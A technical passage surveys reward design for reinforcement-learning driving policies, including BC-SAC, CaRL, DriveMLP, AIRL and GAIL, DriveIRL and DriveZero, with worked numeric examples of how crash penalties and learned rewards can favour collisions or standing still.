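The collision term is based on distance, but it gives almost no warning of a fast frontal crash. At 20 metres per second, a car covers the last metre in a twentieth of a second, less than the interval between two frames of the recordings. So nearly all the precursor states have a collision reward of zero, and the policy has to learn from the return that a penalty is coming. The term is more useful when a car passes too close to a parked vehicle. Despite its weakness in frontal crashes, the distance-based reward led to fewer failures than a reward of −1 for each safety event and 0 otherwise.

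The training data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. To find the hardest scenarios, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether an existing planner would have a collision or a near miss. All four policies in the table were trained on the hardest tenth of the scenarios. The table shows how often each policy collided or left the road in ten-second tests, and how far it drove compared with the recorded driver.

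| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL (adversarial imitation) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Written reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenarios, BC-SAC had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods, but MGAIL did slightly better across all scenarios. BC-SAC also covered less distance, so some of its advantage may have come from driving more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress increased the distance without much loss of safety, but a large reward led to more failures.

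The policy with only the written reward covered the least distance but had the most failures across all scenarios, so driving slowly was not enough by itself. The other cars replayed their recorded movements, so they could run into a car that had fallen behind its recorded position. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures each from BC-SAC and MGAIL, and collisions of this kind made up 15 of BC-SAC's and six of MGAIL's. Minor side collisions, which the distance-based term is well suited to prevent, made up eight of BC-SAC's and 16 of MGAIL's.

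### Too small to deter, or too large to drive

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, use a simpler reward and no demonstrations. At each step, the car earns

percentage of the route completed in that step × soft penalties − T.

The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1 that reduce the reward for violations such as speeding. A collision or another serious violation ends the episode, so the car can't earn reward for the rest of the route. T is a final penalty of 1 for collisions and running a red light, and 0 otherwise.

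It may seem strange to charge only 1 for a collision when a whole route is worth 100. Suppose the route is 1,500 metres long, so that every 15 metres earns 1. A car travelling at 20 metres per second is 30 metres from a lorry that will block the road until the episode ends. Full braking stops the car after 25 metres, while holding speed takes it 30 metres and into the lorry. Without discounting or soft penalties, the returns are:

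| T | Full braking | Crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.67 | −8 |

With no final penalty, crashing has the higher return because it gets the car five metres further. A penalty of 1 is enough to reverse this. If the lorry might move off, the car would also lose the rest of the route by crashing, which is a much stronger deterrent. That deterrent weakens towards the end of the route. With 2% left, a crash lowers the return by at most 3.

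A T of 10 gives the right ranking too, but it could stop an untrained car from learning to drive. Suppose such a car can stay parked and earn 0, or set off and earn the amounts in the table, and suppose it manages to brake in time with probability q. With a T of 10, setting off has an expected return of

1.67q − 8(1 − q),

which is above zero only if q is greater than about 0.83. A car that has never driven can't brake that reliably, so it does better by staying parked and never gets the practice it needs. With a T of 1, setting off is worthwhile even if the car crashes every time. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small for this reason. The cost is that driving beats staying parked at almost any crash rate, so the reward has no useful indifference point.

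A car can learn to stand still even without a large crash penalty. The reward used to train Roach, an earlier planner for the CARLA simulator, adds together separate hand-written terms for speed, position and heading. When Jaeger and colleagues trained a policy on this reward with 1,024 samples per update, the car failed to drive on many routes because it still earned the position and heading rewards while stationary. The policy's driving score was 2 out of 100, compared with 38 for a policy trained on their own reward with the same number of samples. With 256 samples per update, however, Roach's reward produced the higher score, 34 compared with 21.

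Roach's reward caused a similar problem at traffic lights. A car stopped at a red light gets the full speed reward, so some policies learned to stay stopped through the green light and wait for the next red one.

One baseline in *DriveVLM-RL* was nearly stationary. A car that hardly moves can have few collisions without having learned to avoid them, so collision rates only make sense alongside the distance driven.

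After training on 300 million samples, CaRL's driving score rose to 64. The best imitation planner in the comparison scored 62, and a rule-based planner with extra information about the test scenarios scored 73. Jaeger and colleagues had to change the reward for nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. Each nuPlan test lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and a car that had already finished would lose no reward by crashing. They therefore added a constant bonus for every step, deliberately using survival bias.

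### Staying close to the recorded driver

Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, return to demonstrations but don't train a discriminator. Their simulator replays a recorded scene with the learner in place of the recorded driver. At every step, it compares the learner with where that driver was at the same moment. The position reward is

exp(−α₁ × distance between the cars / distance the recorded driver moved in that step),

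with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A similar term compares the two speeds, and the total is a weighted average of both. The episode ends with a fixed penalty if the learner leaves the road, hits something or strays too far from the recorded path.

This reward gives earlier warning of a crash than the others in this section. Suppose the recorded driver, travelling at 20 metres per second, starts braking at full strength 40 metres from the lorry, while the learner holds its speed. With steps of a tenth of a second and α₁ = 1, the learner's position reward falls from 1 to 0.54 after half a second, when it could still stop. After a full second, one second before impact, the reward is 0.04. The learner is compared with what a driver did in this particular scene, so the recording supplies the safe path, whereas a discriminator compares the learner with everything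 in the recordings, including all the times when holding speed was fine.

That only works if the recorded path is a good guide from wherever the learner has ended up. Suppose the recorded driver changed lanes early and passed the lorry at a steady speed, but the learner missed the lane change and is now heading for the lorry. If the learner holds its speed, it stays level with the recorded driver and gets the full speed reward and some of the position reward until impact. If it brakes, it gets less of both rewards and falls further behind until the episode ends with the same fixed penalty as a crash. If braking ends the episode no later than the collision would have, crashing has the higher return. The reward then meets the criterion for an error even though it includes a crash penalty.

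Canevaro and colleagues say their rules for ending an episode mark where the recording stops being a valid guide, and are not preferences about driving. But the policy is still trained on the penalty. A separate, larger penalty for collisions would make stopping behind the lorry the better choice.

The results are strong. Canevaro and colleagues trained the same small network in four ways and tested it on nuPlan, both with replayed traffic and with traffic that reacts to the car:

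| Training method | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| AIRL | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Cloning with a written safety reward, as in BC-SAC | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Distance to the recorded driver | 90.4 | 86.5 |

These are overall scores out of 100 that combine progress, time to collision, speed and comfort, and drop to zero for any run with a serious violation such as a collision. They don't show how many crashes each method had, or how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The gap between AIRL and the distance-based reward may also partly reflect how hard AIRL is to train, since it was unstable on nuPlan even with added measures to steady its discriminator. In a much simpler highway simulator, the two were close, with 9.3% of episodes ending early under AIRL and 7.3% under the distance-based reward.

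CaRL scored 91.3 and 90.6 on the same two nuPlan tests. Its reward uses no data from human drivers, but it includes an explicit rule that a collision ends the journey.

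## What happens when the learned reward is used again

Suppose a reward learned from demonstrations gives +1 for holding speed towards a stopped lorry, at a distance where the car could still brake. The harm this causes depends on what engineers do with the reward next. They can delete it and keep only the policy, train another policy on it, use it in a planner to choose between paths, or use it to create simulated drivers for testing other cars.

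### Keeping the policy and deleting the reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that GAIL aims only to recover the expert's policy. The finished car computes no rewards, so the +1 can affect it only through what the policy learned in training. If the policy often reached that distance at speed during training, and crashing had the higher return, it may have learned to hold its speed. If it never got there, the +1 had no influence, but the policy's behaviour in such an unfamiliar state is still hard to predict. Either way, engineers can test the policy directly in closed loop.

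Reusing the final discriminator as a reward is riskier, because the better the training went, the less information it contains. Once the policy matches the experts, an ideal D is 0.5 wherever either of them goes, so Fu and colleagues conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. Under GAIL's formula, the reward would be 0.69 at every step, whether the car was cruising on an empty road or braking hard behind a lorry. A new policy would learn only to prolong the episode, like the hopping robot that Kostrikov and colleagues trained on a constant reward. Under the AIRL formula, the reward would be 0 at every step and the policy would learn nothing.

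Real training stops short of a perfect match, so the final discriminator can still partly tell the policy from the experts, using whatever differences remain. If the last policy brakes at the right moments but a little jerkily, the scores will mostly reflect jerkiness. An untrained policy has the more basic problem that it crashes. The discriminator may have learned to recognise crashes in early rounds, but later rounds could have erased this if it was trained on recent policy trajectories, as Koeberle and colleagues trained theirs. They also state that their discriminator's reward does not recover the expert's true reward.

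### Training another policy on it

While the adversarial loop is running, it can lower a reward that leads the policy into crashes, but a frozen reward stays the same however often the new policy crashes.

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to produce a reward that people could reuse, including in a changed environment. Its discriminator has the form

D = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and f is a learned score. D still approaches 0.5 as the policy comes to match the expert, but now this requires e^f to equal π(a|s). The score f therefore still contains the expert's action probabilities when D has become uninformative.

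Those probabilities describe what the expert did in the original environment, which may be the wrong thing to do in a new one. Potential-based shaping causes a related problem. If a learned reward depends on the state and the action, any shaping in it reflects where that action led during training.

Suppose the demonstrations come from a car, and the new policy will control a heavy van. At a certain distance from a lorry, gentle braking stops the car but not the van, while hard braking stops both. The true reward is 0 for gentle braking, −1 for hard braking and −4 for a crash. The learned reward adds 5 for any action that took the car to a safe stop, and subtracts 5 when the episode ends from there. Without discounting, the returns are:

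| | True return | Learned return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car, gentle braking | 0 | 0 |
| Car, hard braking | −1 | −1 |
| Van, gentle braking (crash) | −4 | +1 |
| Van, hard braking | −1 | −1 |

The two rewards agree perfectly for the car. In the van, gentle braking still earns the 5 for a safe stop, but the van never reaches that stop, so the learned reward never subtracts the 5. The crash therefore has the higher return, even though the learned reward gives the crash itself the right value.

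Fu and colleagues avoid this by splitting f into a shaping term and a reward that depends only on the state, so the reward can't include a bonus for where an action used to lead. They prove that the learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant under the conditions described earlier (the true reward depends only on the state, each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, and the states are sufficiently connected). In their experiments, AIRL did about as well as GAIL when the environment stayed the same and much better when it changed.

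Driving fits these conditions poorly because traffic is unpredictable and passengers care about actions such as hard braking as well as where the car is. The result also leaves a constant in the reward unknown, and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates it with the same constant. If the constant makes most step rewards negative, it can create termination bias.

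In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) respond to criticisms that AIRL imitates experts poorly, that its rewards transfer poorly, and that its proof depends on an idealised condition. They found that AIRL imitates experts much better with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also rewards varied behaviour. But the reward learned this way contains an extra term that depends on the policy's action probabilities in the original environment. They therefore recommend using a different algorithm, PPO, to learn the reward, and soft actor-critic only to train the new policy.

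They also show that the original condition on connected states does not guarantee that AIRL can recover a transferable reward. Their counterexample has three states that satisfy the condition. From the middle state, the system stays put, moves to one outer state or moves to the other, each with probability 1/3, and it never leaves an outer state.

If one outer state stands for arriving and the other for crashing, this is a very simple driving task. A task with two permanent endings always breaks Zhang and colleagues' stricter condition, no matter how irregular the traffic is before the ending. Such tasks are an exception to their argument that real environments will easily satisfy the condition, because real data rarely contain the exact linear relationships that would break it.

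### A small average error can still cause crashes

A learned reward can have a very low average error and still cause these problems, because the average depends on which situations the data contain.

Suppose a car has one last chance to stop. The true reward is 0 for braking and −100 for holding speed. The learned reward is also 0 for braking but +1 for holding speed, an error of 101. If one example in 20,000 shows a car holding speed and the rest show braking, the average error across the examples is about 0.005. A policy that maximises the learned reward still holds speed every time and gets a true reward of −100.

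An average error below 0.005 would rule this out, because the policy can choose wrongly only if the errors for the two actions add up to at least 100, which makes the average at least 100/20,000. If holding speed became ten times rarer in the data, the threshold would be ten times lower. If the data contained no examples of holding speed, even an average error of zero would not guarantee that the car brakes.

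Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved general results of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given data distribution that covers every possibility, a low enough error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions for which a policy trained on the learned reward can do badly.

These results compare a learned reward with the true one, so they apply most directly to models that learn from scored examples. *DriveReward* (2026) describes such a model for driving, which predicts the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), a benchmark score covering collisions, time to collision, progress and comfort. The researchers used its predictions as the reward for fine-tuning three driving policies. In another experiment, they added some of the model's predictions to a rule-based reward, which improved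 safety but slightly reduced efficiency. A discriminator's training doesn't involve true rewards, so a low classification error provides even less assurance.

Reusing the learned reward can be unsafe because optimisation searches for high rewards, and some of the highest may be mistakes. A driver who never rushes towards a stopped lorry would never encounter the +1, but a policy in training might find it and learn to return to that state. Such a mistake leads to a crash only if the policy can reach the state and the extra reward outweighs the reward lost by crashing.

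### Choosing a path in a planner

In a planner, a wrong score can affect the car without any further training. The planner generates possible paths, scores each one and follows the one with the highest score. Suppose one path in 1,000 is dangerous but scores higher than any safe path, and the planner draws its paths independently. It has about a 1% chance of choosing a dangerous path if it considers 10 paths, and almost a 10% chance if it considers 100. Considering more paths can therefore make the driving worse.

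In 2022, the self-driving company Motional tested a planner of this kind, DriveIRL, on public roads. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues trained its scoring model on about 556 hours of human driving in Las Vegas (*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Hand-written software usually generates 50 to 150 paths for the model to score, ranging from braking at 5 metres per second squared to accelerating at 1.5. Training raises the score of the path closest to the one the human drove, relative to the other paths.

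A separate safety filter removes some of the paths before the model scores them. For each path, it calculates what would happen if the car followed the path for one second and then braked at 2.5 metres per second squared, while every other vehicle braked at 3.5. The filter rejects the path if the car would come within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead.

A car approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres in the first second and about 87 more while braking, which builds up gradually. The filter therefore rejects holding speed at any gap below about 109 metres. A wrongly high learned score for holding speed at 40 metres wouldn't matter, because the filter would have removed that path long before.

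The filter doesn't correct the learned reward, so the car is still exposed to mistakes the filter doesn't cover. The filter's distance check applies only to the vehicle ahead, and that vehicle might brake harder than 3.5 metres per second squared. If the lorry first came into view at 40 metres, even the hardest-braking path would need all 40 metres to stop. No path would pass the filter, so the planner would need a separate rule for emergencies.

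In 3,000 simulated scenarios, the collision rate was 0.3% without the filter and 0.1% with it, and the tailgating rate fell from 1.7% to 0.6%. The difference in collisions comes from only a handful of cases. The other vehicles replayed recorded movements, so they couldn't react.

The learned model had also benefited from safety checks during training, even in the test without the filter. Training normally requires the path it favours to be safe as well as close to the human's. In a separate set of 1,000 scenarios, removing the safety requirement raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 3.6%. Removing time to collision from the model's inputs raised it to 5.5%, even though the model still received the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. Time to collision also covers other road users, which may be why removing it had such a large effect.

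Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route on the Las Vegas Strip. The safety driver took over where the rules required it, and twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the safety driver took over only where the rules required it. A learned scorer could therefore handle some dense traffic, but the distances are far too short to compare accident rates.

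### Predicting what other drivers will do

A planner can also use a learned reward to predict other people's driving. If the reward gives a dangerous state a high score, the planner predicts that another driver will enter it. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink tested such a model, the one with the collision feature based only on distance.

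They took 5,581 lane changes from drone recordings of German motorways and tried to learn a separate reward from each. The fitting worked for 3,279. They then put a simulated driver in each of those original situations, gave it perfect knowledge of where the nearby cars would go, and let it maximise the reward it had learned there. All the human drivers had changed lanes safely. The simulated drivers did the following:

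| Behaviour | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Changed lanes | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind another vehicle | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Many of the collisions had the same cause. A human driver had safely moved into a busy lane, close enough to other cars for the collision feature to be high. With the available features, the learning procedure could fit this behaviour only by giving collisions a low weight. Even with that weight, the busy lane had a lower reward, so the simulated driver, which maximised the reward exactly, stayed in its lane. It then ran into the vehicle ahead because the low weight applied there too.

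The short planning horizon probably led to more collisions. The simulated driver looked only 0.2 seconds ahead, during which a car at motorway speed travels about 6 metres. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that each reward came from a single lane change, although they expect that more data would help only slightly. The collision rate therefore applies to this combination of features, fitting and planning, not to inverse reinforcement learning in general.

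They did not connect the model to an automated car, but they describe how its errors could affect one. If the car wrongly predicts that a neighbour will stay in its lane, it may accelerate into the space the neighbour is about to enter. If it expects other drivers to leave much smaller gaps than they do, it may become too cautious.

### Testing a car against simulated drivers

If a simulator uses learned drivers as traffic, an error in their reward can distort the results of safety tests on a different car. Suppose a new automated car often cuts in too closely, and 2% of these manoeuvres would lead to a collision in real traffic. If the simulated drivers have learned to hold their speed when they should brake, the collision rate in the test might be 10%. The developers could then blame the simulator and dismiss all the crashes, including the ones that would really happen.

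Adding a large collision penalty to the simulated drivers' reward could cause the opposite error. If they always braked in time, the dangerous manoeuvre would pass the test without a collision. A test therefore needs simulated drivers who make mistakes about as often as real ones, and a low collision rate is not enough to show that they do.

Koeberle and colleagues wanted drivers for this purpose. To reduce the collisions under GAIL, they tried combining its reward with their hand-written one. One version simply averaged the two rewards. Another calculated a policy update for each reward and, where the updates conflicted, removed the conflicting parts. They then trained this second version on a mixture of replayed and reacting traffic. The results were:

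| Training | Collisions, replayed traffic | Collisions, reacting traffic | Average distance from recorded path over 15 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIL | 40% | 78% | 4.66 m |
| Average of the two rewards | 32% | 77% | 6.11 m |
| Separate updates | 28% | 66% | 4.60 m |
| Separate updates, mixed traffic | 10% | 32% | 4.65 m |

The collision penalty helped, but training in mixed traffic made a larger difference. GAIL and the best version stayed equally close to the recorded paths, even though GAIL collided four times as often in replayed traffic. A developer who chose simulated drivers only by how closely they followed recorded paths could easily choose the wrong ones. Even the best version crashed far too often to stand in for real drivers.

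### Leaving collisions to explicit rules

Many newer driving systems don't rely on demonstrations to teach them that collisions are bad. BC-SAC and CaRL both include collisions in a written reward. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the car maker Xiaomi EV, describes a system that doesn't copy human driving and uses recorded traffic only for starting scenes and destinations.

Xiaomi's engineers first trained a policy, DriveRL, that receives exact information about the road and other vehicles. At each step, its reward is

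penalty for a serious safety event, or, if there is none, bonus for reaching the goal + (product of six quality scores) / 110.

The quality scores lie between 0 and 1 and cover safety, traffic rules and comfort. A run lasts at most 110 steps, so the quality scores can contribute no more than 1 in total. As in CaRL, a serious event also ends the run. The recordings can't cause this reward to favour tailgating, though its design can still have faults.

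On the nuPlan benchmark, DriveRL scored 95.2 with replayed traffic and 94.3 with reacting traffic on the main set of scenarios, ahead of every other planner in the comparison. DriveRL also used its reward again while driving, to compare up to 64 possible next actions. For each action, it simulated five steps ahead and added the reward over those steps to a learned estimate of the later return. It replaced the policy's usual choice only if another action scored better by a set margin. Widening the search from 8 candidates to 64 raised the average score across six tests from 93.1 to 93.6.

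A second policy, DriveZero itself, uses cameras and learns to copy DriveRL's paths. It proposes 64 paths, and a learned model scores them and picks one, as in DriveIRL. This model could still give a dangerous path a high score, but its training includes information about which proposals would collide or come too close to colliding, which training on crash-free recordings does not provide.

On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned paths, DriveZero matched the human drivers' overall score of 94.8. It scored lower than they did on avoiding collisions, 99.0 compared with 100, and made up the difference by making more progress. In a test with a smaller vision model, replacing human paths with DriveRL's in training didn't by itself improve the score, which was 93.9 with human paths and 93.6 with DriveRL's. The score rose to 94.4 only when DriveRL also demonstrated routes that the human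 drivers hadn't taken.

HUGSIM is a harder test because the car's own actions determine what its cameras show next. In one example, when the vehicle ahead braked suddenly, a competing planner that had learned from human paths kept its speed and hit it, while a version of DriveZero with extra simulated training data slowed down in time. But across the benchmark, that version completed only 54.5% of the route on average. Xiaomi has put DriveRL in a small fleet of vehicles and demonstrated it on a crowded city road. The demonstration shows that DriveRL can drive there, but doesn't measure how often it would crash.
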